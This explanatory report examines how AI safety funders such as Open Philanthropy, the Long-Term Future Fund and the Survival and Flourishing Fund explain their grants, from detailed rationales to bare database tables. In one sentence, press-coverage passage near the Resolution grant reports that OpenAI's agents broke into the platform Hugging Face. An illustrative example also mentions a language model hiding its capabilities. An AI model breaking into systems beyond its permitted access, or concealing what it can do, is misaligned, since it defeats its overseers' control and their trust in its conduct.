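# What AI safety funders publish about their grants: rationales, payout reports and retrospectives

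## The three funders and the kinds of statement they publish

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Some of the people who do it work for AI companies. Others work in charities, in university groups or on their own, and many of these depend on grants. Three funders have paid for much of this independent work: Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Their legal forms differ, but in each case the people who choose the grants are not simply spending their own endowment. Where the money comes from and who chooses the grants affect how much each funder has reason to explain.

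Coefficient Giving mostly directs the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, through their foundation Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* (2025) says the couple want to spend that fortune within their lifetimes. Other donors are a growing minority, and supplied over $200 million of the more than $1 billion the organisation directed across all causes in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). The organisation expects to commit over $1 billion to AI safety (technical research, security and fieldbuilding) in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

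Coefficient Giving LLC, which employs most of the organisation's staff, generally pays no grants itself. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes the usual route, in which a staff member, the grant investigator, finds a possible recipient, asks about its plans and budget, and writes up the case for senior colleagues. If they approve, the LLC sends a formal recommendation to a body that can pay, which may be the Good Ventures Foundation, the organisation's own grantmaking arm, Coefficient Giving Advisors, Inc., or a public charity such as the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which hosts donor-advised funds (accounts from which a donor recommends grants that the charity makes in its own name). The paying body carries out legal checks and makes the final decision. In practice, Coefficient Giving's staff usually make the choice, since more than 99.5 per cent of the grants that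 senior staff conditionally approve are paid. By 2026 a typical grant needed active sign-off from only one person besides the investigator.

Coefficient Giving therefore answers first to the donors and charities that act on its recommendations, and it can do so privately. Its standard process produces an internal writeup, so the reasons for a grant usually exist in writing even when the public can't find them. Evidence about results is less complete. Investigators commonly check in with recipients every six months, by phone or form, but the organisation does not ask for formal written reports by default.

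The LTFF pooled donations from the public, and its managers chose which projects to fund. It opened in 2017 as part of EA Funds, a donation service that grew out of effective altruism (a movement whose members try to work out how money and careers can do the most good). EA Funds later merged into the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity. Most of the fund's managers had other jobs. EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that the fund deliberately relied on people who spent most of their time on the kind of work they wanted to support. The charity carried the legal risk, and the manager who wrote the notice admits to having fitted the choice of grants to what the charity could handle. But it was the donors to whom the fund owed an account of its grants. The LTFF had a balance of about $3.7 million when EA Funds closed it in 2026 and launched the Transformative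 AI Fund with a full-time team.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) describes itself as a website that organises materials for donations and says it is not a grantmaking entity. It holds no fund, and the money comes chiefly from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and an early investor in the AI companies DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list* (2026). Evaluators known as recommenders put numerical values on applications, and an algorithm turns these into recommended amounts. SFF calls this procedure the S-process. In the 2025 round, Tallinn was the only funder, and twelve recommenders, three of them anonymous, worked for him. He set how far to defer to each of them and could adjust the amounts at the end, according to SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). Survival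 and Flourishing Corp, a separate company whose main client is Tallinn, pays the grants that go to businesses. SFF recommended $34.33 million in the 2025 round, and for 2026 it expects $20 million to $40 million, part of it for climate change and animal welfare.

SFF is therefore accountable to Tallinn. After recommending a grant, it generally does not track what the recipient does, and it leaves any reporting requirements to whoever pays.

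### Three questions, and the statements that bear on them

An outsider can ask what a grant paid for, why the funder chose that recipient and amount, and what resulted. Anyone with the payment records can answer the first question. Only the people who made the decision can answer the second with authority, and they may disagree with each other or forget. The third requires someone to check later, and a full answer includes the grant's counterfactual impact, which is the difference it made compared with what would have happened without it.

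Funders publish several kinds of statement that are easy to confuse. To illustrate the differences, suppose that in March 2024 a funder gives $180,000 to Larchfield Lab, an imaginary group of two researchers, for a year's work on a test to detect when a language model is hiding what it can do.

| Kind of statement | Definition | What it would contain for Larchfield |
|---|---|---|
| Grant listing | A database or table entry with recipient, amount, date and at most a line of purpose, without reasons | Larchfield Lab, $180,000, March 2024, "research on model evaluations" |
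| Grant rationale | A published text that gives the funder's reasons for making one particular grant | Few groups build such tests, and the lead researcher's earlier work was good. Neither researcher has run a budget before. The funder sees an even chance that an AI company will adopt the test by 2026 |
| Payout report | A fund's periodic account of all grants made in a stated period, with or without reasons for each | An entry among thirty others for early 2024, which might be a single line or several paragraphs |
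| Request for proposals (RFP) | A public call that says what kind of work a funder wants to pay for and on what terms | No mention of Larchfield. In autumn 2023 the funder invites proposals for tests of hidden capabilities and offers up to $250,000 a year |
| Retrospective | A published look back that compares what earlier grants achieved with what the funder expected of them | In 2026 the test works, but no company uses it. One researcher left after four months. The funder now thinks another donor would have paid for the project |

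The listing covers the first question, often only in part. In the SFF table for 2025, METR, a group that measures what AI models can do, appears with a total of $548,000, but $428,000 of that is a pledge to match gifts from other donors, so METR receives it only if those donors give. The purpose column reads "General support", which means the recipient may spend the money on anything within its mission. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, had to sort 89 organisations by cause from their websites, and found that about 86 per cent of the money went to AI. The receiving charity may also be a different body from the one doing the work. If Larchfield had no charitable status, it would need a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives and administers money on a project's behalf.

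Some fuller listings state a grant's purpose, which can be mistaken for a rationale. In one entry, Open Philanthropy recorded $500,000 over two years to TropIQ Health Sciences for malaria research and added that the project would look for drugs to put on bednets. A rationale would include claims a reader could disagree with, such as why the funder thought this approach promising, what it doubted, or why it preferred the project to other uses of the money.

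Payout reports vary for the opposite reason, because their definition sets the period they cover but not how detailed each entry must be. EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021), for example, specifies that a $41,869 grant was for the third and fourth years of a doctorate in machine learning, with a focus on AI forecasting, but keeps the recipient anonymous.

A funder publishes an RFP before making any grants, and it covers a whole class of them. It can explain why the funder cares about tests for hidden capabilities, and that explanation would apply to a grant to Larchfield, but it could not explain why Larchfield won and another applicant lost. A retrospective needs a prior expectation to measure against. If the funder never wrote down what it hoped for, a later account of a successful project may be accurate and still leave readers unable to tell whether the funder judged well or was lucky. This links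 the second and third questions, since a rationale with a stated probability makes an honest retrospective much easier to write.

The last three sources are exit notices, SFF's published results and annual tax returns. An exit notice is a public statement that a funder will stop funding an area or will close. Larchfield would learn from it not to expect a renewal, though not necessarily why it won the first grant. SFF's published results show how the recommended total breaks down between groups of recommenders, so for Larchfield they might show $120,000 from one group and $60,000 from another, with no explanation of either amount. Funders choose whether to publish the other sources described here, but US law requires the tax returns. Public charities and other exempt organisations file Form 990, and private foundations file Form 990-PF.

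### Who needs the answers

Small donors most clearly need these statements, because they have no other access to a funder's reasoning. Giving What We Can, which advises people on where to donate, had evaluated the LTFF and relied on the result. When the Transformative AI Fund replaced it, Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* said that the old evaluation could not carry over to a new team with a different scope. EA Funds had given much the same reason for retiring the LTFF name, which was that the fund's track record mostly reflected particular people's judgement. If that is right, a list of past recipients is weak evidence for a donor, who can better assess that judgement from the reasons for the grants and how well those reasons held up.

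Sometimes the reasons come from an individual rather than the fund. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who has served three times as an SFF recommender, publishes his own assessments of organisations for other donors. These are useful, but they give the views of only one of twelve recommenders. He also warns in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Mowshowitz, 2025) that the process is "highly time constrained" and that he could not seriously investigate every promising application.

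Applicants have a more practical interest. A Coefficient Giving investigation typically takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the potential recipient's time, which a group can save if it can tell in advance that it has no chance. SFF gives applicants no individual guidance and offers feedback only to those it recommends. It suggests that anyone wondering what it supports look at its past recommendations. A rejected applicant therefore has to infer what successful applicants had in common from a table of amounts, even though the recommenders change from round to round.

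Other funders want to know where money is still short. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) gives recommendations beyond the level Tallinn was paying for, so that other donors could take them up. The amounts are very useful for this purpose, but a funder would also need reasons to know whether Tallinn stopped because he doubted an organisation or only because the budget ran out.

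Lastly, critics look for errors and for conflicts of interest, which are common in a small field and which outsiders can assess only if someone has written them down. Part of the LTFF's remaining money is due to go through Lightcone Commons, a funding platform that one of the fund's managers had recently started. EA Funds disclosed the connection, and the platform waived its fees. A reader replied beneath the notice that the fees mattered less than the likelihood that much of the money would go to friends and former colleagues of the people distributing it. The reader thought this was inevitable, and acceptable if people recognised it. Coefficient Giving's chief executive mentions in a footnote to his 2025 letter that his wife works for MATS, a research training programme that he presents in the letter as an early success.

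The three funders do not necessarily owe the same account of their grants. Someone who gave $100 to the LTFF let its managers choose the grants and took no part in their discussions. EA Funds described its duty to such donors as "maximising the expected impact of the money they entrusted to us", within the fund's scope. Taken literally, this is a duty to get results, and a part-time manager could argue that writing reports takes time away from applications. But donors cannot tell whether the managers kept to that duty if they never hear what their money funded, or why. Managers who pool other people's donations therefore seem to have some obligation to report on them.

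Tallinn, by contrast, takes part in the process, can change the outcome, and gives his own money. He has still published accounts of his giving. In *Jaan Tallinn’s Philanthropic Pledge* (Tallinn, 2020), he made a public commitment for 2020 to 2024. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2025) reports $51 million of endpoint grants for 2024, his term for money that reaches final recipients, against a commitment of $42 million. It counts $2 million of overhead and software development separately. Readers can use these figures to check that he gave what he promised. If he also owes them reasons for his grants, it must be because of something other than a donor's trust, perhaps the tax relief on charitable giving or the influence he gains by funding so much of a small field. Both arguments have some force, but neither gives anyone the same claim to an explanation as a donor whose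 own money is in the pool.

Coefficient Giving is somewhere between the two, with one dominant source of money and a growing number of others. Having more donors doesn't necessarily lead a funder to publish more. Longview Philanthropy, which also advises donors and runs funds, sends reports on its private funds directly to their donors. Longview's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* states that this allows those funds to support riskier or confidential projects. A funder with a few dozen large donors can satisfy them all with private reports and publish nothing, but a public report is the easiest way to reach thousands of small donors.

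## Open Philanthropy's grant rationales: from full writeups to database entries

In its early years, Open Philanthropy published an in-depth explanation of most of its grants. It cut back in stages over about ten years. By the time it became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, it no longer wrote even a short page for most grants and instead listed recipients and amounts in tables. Its writeups of two AI grants from 2016 and 2017 show how much a full rationale could include and what it could still omit.

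### Writing in depth as the default

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and led it during these years, noted in *Key Questions about Philanthropy, Part 3* (2015) that many funders ask recipients for long documents about their plans, strengths and weaknesses. Open Philanthropy's staff instead wrote the case for each grant themselves, drawing on conversations and existing documents. This spared recipients some work and let the funder control the quality of the text. Recipients generally signed an agreement stating that they should expect a public writeup. The writeups usually covered plans for follow-up and the grant's goals, though these goals were often long-term or very general.

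An early AI example is *Future of Life Institute grant*, published on the website of GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew. The Future of Life Institute had invited research proposals in the first half of 2015 for about $6 million in grants from a programme funded by Elon Musk. Open Philanthropy worked closely with the institute while it received and evaluated the proposals, then made a grant of its own. Open Philanthropy described the page as a summary of its rationale, and the institute's staff reviewed it before publication.

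Open Philanthropy let staff make exceptions and write very little about a grant when this would save time, or when the recipient was uncomfortable with what the funder wanted to say. The entry then linked to an explanation of these exceptions. Open Philanthropy did not say which reason applied, because it wanted to be able to make exceptions without drawing attention to the grant. Readers could still tell that the rationale had been left out deliberately.

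### The 2016 grant to MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that does mathematics and computer science research intended to reduce risks from advanced AI. It began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and turned to full-time technical research in 2013. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records a $500,000 general support award in August 2016. MIRI (2016) announced the grant on 6 September as its largest to date.

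Open Philanthropy made the grant despite "strong reservations" about MIRI's research, and explained why in more than 3,000 words. A reader who saw only the listing would probably conclude that the funder thought well of the research. Staff other than the investigators wrote the text, and MIRI reviewed it. The staff said it mainly represented the opinions of Karnofsky and two programme officers, Nick Beckstead and Daniel Dewey.

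The doubts concerned Agent Foundations, MIRI's main research programme, which studies in theory how a highly reliable AI system would reason. Part of it deals with logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to logical statements that would take too much computation to check. Another part asks how a system could reason reliably about computations similar or identical to its own. Few people outside MIRI worked on such questions, so the funder set up an unusually thorough review:

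1. MIRI chose five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. At the funder's request, the selection favoured newer staff, because the funder wanted to know what an additional researcher would contribute.
2. Four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, shared the review of four of the papers, with two advisers on each. The funder also commissioned seven computer science professors and one graduate student as outside reviewers.
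3. MIRI presented the fifth result, which it had not yet written up, to Dewey and Christiano in person.
4. Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research programme and its relevance to safety.
5. The advisers and the three decision-makers met for a day to compare their impressions.

The reviewers mostly found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, though one paper was a clear exception. The funder compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers generally doubted that solving these problems would be crucial. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI (AI powerful enough to change society profoundly) within 20 years.

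Before the review, MIRI predicted that people with limited time would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. If so, a poor verdict from outside reviewers would be weak evidence about the quality of the work. Open Philanthropy reported the prediction, linked to MIRI's comments and admitted that it saw no compelling alternative way to judge progress, apart from the long conversations it was already having. It also published anonymous versions of all the outside reviews of the three already public papers, along with the reviews by advisers who agreed to publication.

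Open Philanthropy's first reason for giving anything was that it was unsure of its own verdict. MIRI had worked on the problem for years when few others did, and Christiano, who had thought about it longest among the advisers, was also the most optimistic. If the research was better than it looked, other funders were unlikely to pay for it. A grant might also bring more researchers into the field and add to the variety of their approaches, and MIRI had recently started a second programme closer to mainstream machine learning. Some of the money recognised past work, since MIRI had written about aligning AI with human values since at least 2001. Open Philanthropy also thought that MIRI's staff deserved something for the time they had spent on the review.

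However, the funder remained unconvinced of MIRI's core work after trying hard to understand the case for it. It doubted that MIRI had any particular advantage in the new machine learning programme. It thought that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made some mainstream researchers dismissive of the whole subject, and it mentioned instances of unprofessional behaviour by staff. MIRI also had little contact with academia and very little practical experience of machine learning. Funders rarely publish such criticism of an organisation they have just decided to support.

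The writeup is just as specific about why the grant was $500,000. MIRI had a budget of about $2 million a year and slightly more than that in reserve. A grant of $1.5 million a year for two years would have let it hire four to six more researchers, but Open Philanthropy rejected this option because it had doubts about Agent Foundations. It saw a case for any amount from zero to $1.5 million a year, and chose the one that would best signal its attitude to MIRI. Readers could not have inferred that attitude from the amount alone, since $500,000 could also have meant that MIRI had asked for no more.

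Open Philanthropy made predictions about renewing the grant, but gave no numerical probabilities. It saw a "strong chance" of renewal after a year, but thought further renewals two or three years later were unlikely unless it saw a stronger case for the research. It planned a more in-depth reassessment in two years. To renew then, it would probably need a clearer argument for the relevance of Agent Foundations, impressive results from the machine learning programme, or some other new benefit.

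Without these published statements, outsiders could not check Open Philanthropy's later decisions against its plan. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute general support* records that the funder renewed the grant in October 2017, with $3.75 million over three years, and mentioned its earlier reservations again. Open Philanthropy had correctly predicted a renewal, but the annual amount rose from $500,000 to $1.25 million, and the commitment ran well past 2018, when the in-depth reassessment was due.

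The 2016 rationale still gave only Open Philanthropy's main conclusions about Agent Foundations, with a promise to add the detailed reasoning later. The anonymous reviews supplied some of that reasoning, but a reader who wanted to dispute the judgement on relevance, the main ground for refusing a larger grant, could see few of the steps behind it.

### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) explains a grant 60 times as large in about half as many words. Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million over three years for OpenAI, which was founded in 2015 and was then a nonprofit working mostly on advancing the state of the art in AI. As part of the arrangement, Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other member became responsible for overseeing its safety and governance work.

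Open Philanthropy expected the benefits to come more from this partnership than from what the money would buy. It argued that the few industry organisations that were trying to build transformative AI and had the talent to lead the field would probably be essential to safety. They could give safety researchers a good place to work, make the subject more respectable and influence policy when it mattered. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted this description best. It considered OpenAI a particularly good partner because OpenAI shared Open Philanthropy's values but started from different assumptions, and because both were in San Francisco.

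Karnofsky expected to visit OpenAI about once a week and to argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research. Open Philanthropy also expected to learn about the field and meet leading researchers. These benefits could justify a grant even if OpenAI would have done the same research without it.

The funder said it would be "prohibitively difficult" to communicate its full thinking on the amount, but it offered several considerations. It was willing to spend a lot on a small chance of a very large effect. If transformative AI arrived within 20 years, it thought OpenAI was fairly likely to be extraordinarily important, with far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. It also preferred not to provide too much of any organisation's budget, and OpenAI had other substantial sources of money. These considerations support a large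 grant, but they don't explain why $30 million was better than $10 million. The MIRI writeup had at least given the range of amounts the funder considered.

Open Philanthropy also gave no separate account of its reservations. The closest it came was describing a disagreement about strategy. OpenAI had stressed distributing AI broadly when it launched, and Open Philanthropy thought this might turn out to be the wrong way to reduce risk. By 2017 Open Philanthropy knew of no clear remaining disagreement, though it said future ones would not surprise it. It did not discuss whether supporting a leading developer might speed up the technology whose risks it wanted to reduce. This is an obvious objection to a grant of general support for such a developer, and readers can't tell whether Open Philanthropy had rejected it for good reasons or given it little weight.

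The follow-up plan was clearer. The funder intended to review the grant informally each year, and in more depth at the end of the three years. It would ask whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to OpenAI's activities or to the funder's own thinking, whether OpenAI was still among the leading groups, and how far the funder agreed with OpenAI's leadership on the risks. The first of these is a direct question about the grant's counterfactual impact, which is rare on grant pages from any period. As with MIRI, the funder set no numerical targets.

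### Personal ties

According to the last two sentences of the OpenAI page, the OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

These ties create a possible conflict of interest in a central step of the argument. The funder relied largely on its technical advisers when it judged that OpenAI and DeepMind best fitted its criteria, and two of those advisers worked at OpenAI. It did not say which advisers it had consulted on this, or whether it had done anything about the possible conflict, such as having someone stand aside from the decision. It did mention discussions with other safety organisations and AI labs, which may have provided an independent check.

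For MIRI, by contrast, Open Philanthropy included no section on relationships, but it mentioned in its account of the review that Christiano might have collaborated on some of MIRI's older papers. It asked for work by newer staff partly to avoid the resulting confusion or conflict of interest. It also reported that Christiano was the most optimistic adviser, and suggested that this might reflect a deeper understanding of the problem. A sceptical reader could suggest that his past work with MIRI had made him more favourable. The page contains the facts a reader needs to raise that question, but not enough to determine which explanation is right.

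Ties of this kind were hard to avoid in 2017, when few people were qualified to judge AI safety work and they often knew each other. Publishing the ties on the grant page put them next to the argument they might have influenced. Shorter pages and tables generally have no obvious place for them, so readers would have to collect them from other sources, such as staff biographies or the footnote about the chief executive's wife in Coefficient Giving's 2025 letter.

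### How the pages became shorter

On 16 September 2016, ten days after MIRI announced its grant, Karnofsky (2016) wrote in *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* that Open Philanthropy had stopped writing in detail about every grant, because the drawbacks had grown and the benefits had shrunk. It would still write in detail about many grants, favouring those that were representative of its thinking or likely to interest readers. For most of the others it would publish the date, amount and recipient, with a link to a page about the focus area. That page would explain why the funder cared about AI risk, for example, but readers would have to work out how a particular grant served that purpose. Karnofsky also preferred the word "openness" from then on, because "transparency" suggested that the funder would explain everything.

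Open Philanthropy begins both the MIRI and OpenAI pages by explaining why it wrote at length: the MIRI work was difficult to assess and other donors were interested, and the OpenAI grant was large and unusually structured. The two pages show the most that Open Philanthropy was prepared to explain, so they are not typical.

Karnofsky also said that programme officers had previously written one document, which made the case to colleagues and then served as the public explanation. By September 2016 they wrote only for colleagues, and other staff wrote a separate public text. This saved the programme officers time but made the public text an extra task. Readers now saw a later summary of the reasoning instead of the document on which the decision rested. According to Open Philanthropy, as of July 2025 the communications team drafted a description of the grant "and why we made it". The investigator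 then approved the wording and could send it to the recipient for corrections.

Many pages barely explained why Open Philanthropy made the grant. It wrote only a few sentences about a $100,000 grant to AI Impacts, a project that studies strategic questions about advanced AI. Open Philanthropy named the investigator and the focus area, and noted that the grant would last two years, go through MIRI, and renew support from December 2016. The page gives readers no way to judge whether AI Impacts was a better choice than another research group, or what the earlier grant had achieved.

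The later MIRI grants show the same change for a single recipient. In 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended another $2,652,500 over two years, more than five times the 2016 amount. It listed the planned activities, including alignment research, workshops and internships, and referred readers to its past writeups for the arguments for and against. The grant investigator was the Committee for Effective Altruism Support, whose members set the amount by vote. Members can vote for similar amounts for different reasons, so even a full account of the arguments might not explain the total. The 2016 rationale had also become a poor guide to the new grant. Open Philanthropy wrote it when MIRI's machine learning programme had barely begun, and used it to argue for a small grant.

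On 17 February 2024, Vasco Grilo counted the paragraphs in the writeup of the largest grant in each of Open Philanthropy's 30 focus areas (*Should the main text of the write-ups of Open Philanthropy's large grants*, 2024). He left out headings and standard lines, such as the investigator's name and references to earlier grants, and counted a bulleted list as one paragraph. The grants averaged $14.2 million in 2022 dollars, and their writeups averaged 2.5 paragraphs. Of the 30 writeups, 23 had only one paragraph.

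The 30 writeups varied widely in length. They averaged 2.5 paragraphs, or 75 in total, but 23 of them had only one paragraph each. The other seven therefore averaged more than seven, so Open Philanthropy was still explaining a few very large grants at some length. Grilo's sample covers all causes, includes few AI grants and combines pages from different years, so it can't show when the decline happened. Paragraph counts are also an imperfect measure of reasoning because they don't distinguish an argument from a description of a budget. But readers would expect the most explanation for the grants in this sample, and Open Philanthropy gave most of them a single paragraph.

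From 2023, Open Philanthropy left the names of most individual recipients off its grant pages, though it still gave the amount and focus area. It also removed names from some older pages. Individuals receive many of the smaller grants in AI safety, and the change protects those who may not want to be publicly linked to an early research grant for the rest of their careers. But outsiders can no longer check whether an unnamed recipient had ties to the person who chose the grant, or find out what the recipient did next.

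### From short pages to tables

In mid-2025, Open Philanthropy's list of AI grants had five fields: title, organisation, focus area, amount and date. It included $1,557,000 to Timaeus for "Operating Expenses" and $775,000 to the University of California, Berkeley for the InterACT Lab. A separate row recorded $59,400 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative for the same lab. The list did not include a reason for funding one lab through two organisations, but most grants then also had their own pages, where a reader could look for one.

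The funder then stopped producing those pages. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, it wrote a page for most grants "from 2012 through mid-2025", with a brief summary of the recipient's work. That description fits the AI Impacts page much better than the MIRI one. The old summaries remain available, but the funder doesn't promise similar ones for newer grants. Each of its funds (the divisions into which it now groups its work) has a database covering the vast majority of that fund's grants. Entries usually appear within a few months, though the funder sometimes waits for the recipient to announce the grant first. Some entries combine several similar grants.

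Even a large grant may have only a brief database entry. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI* (2026), a page on a third-party site, reproduces Coefficient Giving's data on a grant to FAR.AI, a nonprofit that works on AI safety. It lists the recipient, the amount ($28,675,000), the date (September 2025) and the title, "AI Safety Research and Field-building". The amount is close to what OpenAI received in 2017. If the original entry has no more detail than the copy, it describes the general kind of work but not the reasons for funding it, the doubts or the plans for review.

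Grants are easier to total from tables than from essays. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people who seek or give money, adds up the entries in two of Coefficient Giving's funds and reports 226 public grants worth about $400 million for AI safety in 2025, an average of roughly $1.8 million per grant. The digest gives no figure for unpublished AI safety grants because its author did not know one. Coefficient Giving says it publishes the vast majority of its grants, but this refers to the number of grants, and a few large unpublished ones could change the total considerably.

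### Grounds for leaving a grant out

The funder has given reasons for withholding a grant altogether at three points, and they have changed over time.

| Date | Source | Stated grounds |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | Karnofsky | Opponents on a contested issue could anticipate the plans of the funder and its recipients. The public might seriously misinterpret the grant, and an explanation would take too long. People hostile to the funder's goals might harass it |
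| July 2025 | Open Philanthropy | Some recipients live under governments that have targeted people who run charitable projects. Some work on contentious political issues, where publicity could help their opponents prepare. Some ask for privacy |
| November 2025 | Coefficient Giving | Publication could put recipients' safety or privacy at risk, or make their work much less effective, especially in sensitive political or legal environments |

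In 2016, the reasons for not publishing a grant included risks to the funder itself, from harassment and from misunderstanding. The reasons on the 2025 lists all concern recipients or their work. The funder may still leave some grants unpublished to protect itself, since the July 2025 list was explicitly incomplete. Karnofsky also said that Open Philanthropy would generally hold back the basic facts only until it had decided how to communicate about the grant, and that it expected such cases to be rare. The later policies describe grants that the funder does not publish and give no point at which it would reconsider.

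The exception for contentious political work matters most for AI, because more of the field's work can plausibly count as politically sensitive as governments consider AI laws. Grants for lobbying may therefore be much less likely to appear in the database than grants for technical research, so the database may not reliably show how the funder divides its money between the two.

### An early page and a 2026 grant compared

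In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. The grant is 320 times what MIRI received in 2016. The funder explained it publicly in one sentence of a post about its plans, calling it an example of betting big from the start where it has high conviction. Resolution gave more detail in *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, explaining that only $108 million is a base amount and that the other $52 million depends on success in hiring and on the need for computing power.

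The table scores that public statement and two earlier pages on the three questions an outsider can ask of any grant.

| Question | MIRI, 2016 | AI Impacts, renewal of a 2016 grant | Resolution, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the grant pay for? | Answered, with MIRI's budget, reserves and hiring plans | Answered briefly | Answered in outline. The recipient supplied the conditions |
| Why this recipient and this amount? | Mostly answered, without the details of the technical evaluation | Not answered beyond the choice of focus area | The funder named the leader, the kind of work and its own conviction. It gave no reason for the amount |
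| What came of it? | Too early to answer, but the funder stated what would count in favour of renewal | Not answered, although an earlier grant had already run | Too early to answer, and the funder stated no test |

The AI Impacts page is no better than the sentence about Resolution on the second question. Much of the loss therefore came when the funder began to write one paragraph for most grants, well before it gave up separate pages in 2025. Grants have since grown larger. Coefficient Giving made most of its grants over $20 million for global catastrophic risks (AI, pandemics and similar threats) in 2026, and it has shortened its investigations. A thin explanation matters little for a $100,000 renewal, but the funder now gives equally thin ones for some of the largest funding decisions in the field.

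Press coverage sometimes supplies context that a grant page might once have included. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, connected Coefficient Giving's $36 million grant to Redwood Research with Redwood's investigation of OpenAI's agents after they broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Readers learn who funds the investigator, but not what the funder hoped the grant would achieve.

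For the Resolution grant, the most useful missing explanation is why Coefficient Giving was willing to be the only initial funder. In 2017 Open Philanthropy wrote that it was often hesitant to provide too much of an organisation's budget, but that it was comfortable making a large grant to OpenAI because OpenAI had other income. Resolution will start with no other funder and hopes to raise money from others once it has shown success. There may be good reasons to accept this for a new organisation that needs expensive computing power. Coefficient Giving would have had to give them in a writeup like OpenAI's, and readers could then have judged whether they justified $160 million.

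## The Long-Term Future Fund's payout reports and their backlog

In 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund gave reasons for every grant it made. By 2024 it gave them for about one grant in twenty, and some grants had waited a year or more for a report. The fund's part-time managers wrote the reports themselves.

### Reasons for every grant

The Long-Term Future Fund's payout report *April 2019* (2019) records $875,150 in grants to 21 recipients, with a payout date of 21 March. Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, posted a version on the Effective Altruism Forum on 23 April and answered questions there. The managers chose grants through independent votes and discussion, and whoever was most excited about a grant usually wrote it up. Readers therefore heard from someone who knew the case well but was also its strongest supporter, and they learned of other managers' doubts only if the writer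 mentioned them.

The writeups varied widely in length. Matt Wage took two sentences to explain a $40,000 grant to Shahar Avin, who works on role-playing exercises about AI strategy. He wrote that the managers liked Avin's past work and that several people they trusted had recommended him. Alex Zhu used almost the same sentence to justify grants to three independent researchers, saying that their research directions were promising and that he learned a lot about AI safety whenever he talked with them. He also disclosed that he had founded a company with one of them. Habryka wrote most of the long entries. He thought that funders in effective altruism gave too little feedback, and he tried to give the reasons that had actually persuaded him, even when others would have been easier to defend in public.

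One of Habryka's entries concerned a $30,000 grant to Alex Turner, then a third-year doctoral student in computer science. Turner was working on a way to measure how much an AI agent changes its surroundings, so that designers could limit its side effects. Habryka admired that Turner had reviewed mathematics textbooks in public, started on open problems before he had covered all the background, and asked for criticism early. But Habryka thought the research was very unlikely to make much progress on the central problems of AI alignment, and several researchers had told him they agreed. He feared that a grant might draw attention away from better approaches.

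He recommended it anyway because other researchers he trusted, whom he did not name, were excited about Turner's work. He wrote that without them he would not have supported the grant, or at least not one of this size. Readers who shared his doubts could see that these researchers' views had outweighed them, but could not examine the reasons behind those views.

Another entry, for $28,000, would have paid for copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long work of fan fiction meant to teach scientific thinking, as prizes at two mathematics olympiads. Habryka divided the case into three questions: how the book affects readers, whether young mathematicians are a good audience, and whether the team could deliver. He was confident about the first two. He said his evidence was weakest on the third, because he did not know the applicant and had no strong endorsement of him. He relied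 instead on the involvement of two experienced groups and the project's limited potential for harm.

Habryka sometimes also explained the amount he recommended. Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from its users, had asked for $150,000, and he recommended $70,000. Nobody worked on the project full-time, and he hoped the money would help it hire someone who would. He could imagine recommending the full amount if it found a good person.

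The post drew more than 200 comments. One reader called it exceptionally transparent and more informative than a typical GiveWell report, but worried that having to defend every detailed entry against uncharitable or rude replies would discourage Habryka from writing more.

His post listed recommendations, which still had to pass checks by the Centre for Effective Altruism. It had 23 recipients and a total of $923,150, while the fund's own page lists two fewer recipients and $48,000 less. If the other amounts stayed the same, the only two grants that add up to the difference are the $28,000 for the books and one of two $20,000 grants. The fund therefore probably never made the grant for the books, which was one of those it had explained at greatest length.

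The Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) records a smaller next round, with $415,697 going to 13 recipients. The Long-Term Future Fund (2019) posted its reasons on the forum before an 11 October application deadline, again with a summary for each grant, and explained that the length of the write-ups depended on how much time each manager had.

### Less time for writing, 2019 to 2021

Habryka published the report on the November 2019 round, *Long-Term Future Fund* (2020), on 5 January 2020. He began by explaining that the managers had been too busy with internal restructuring, fundraising and discussions about the fund's scope to provide the usual detail. He promised longer explanations of his own reasoning within a few weeks.

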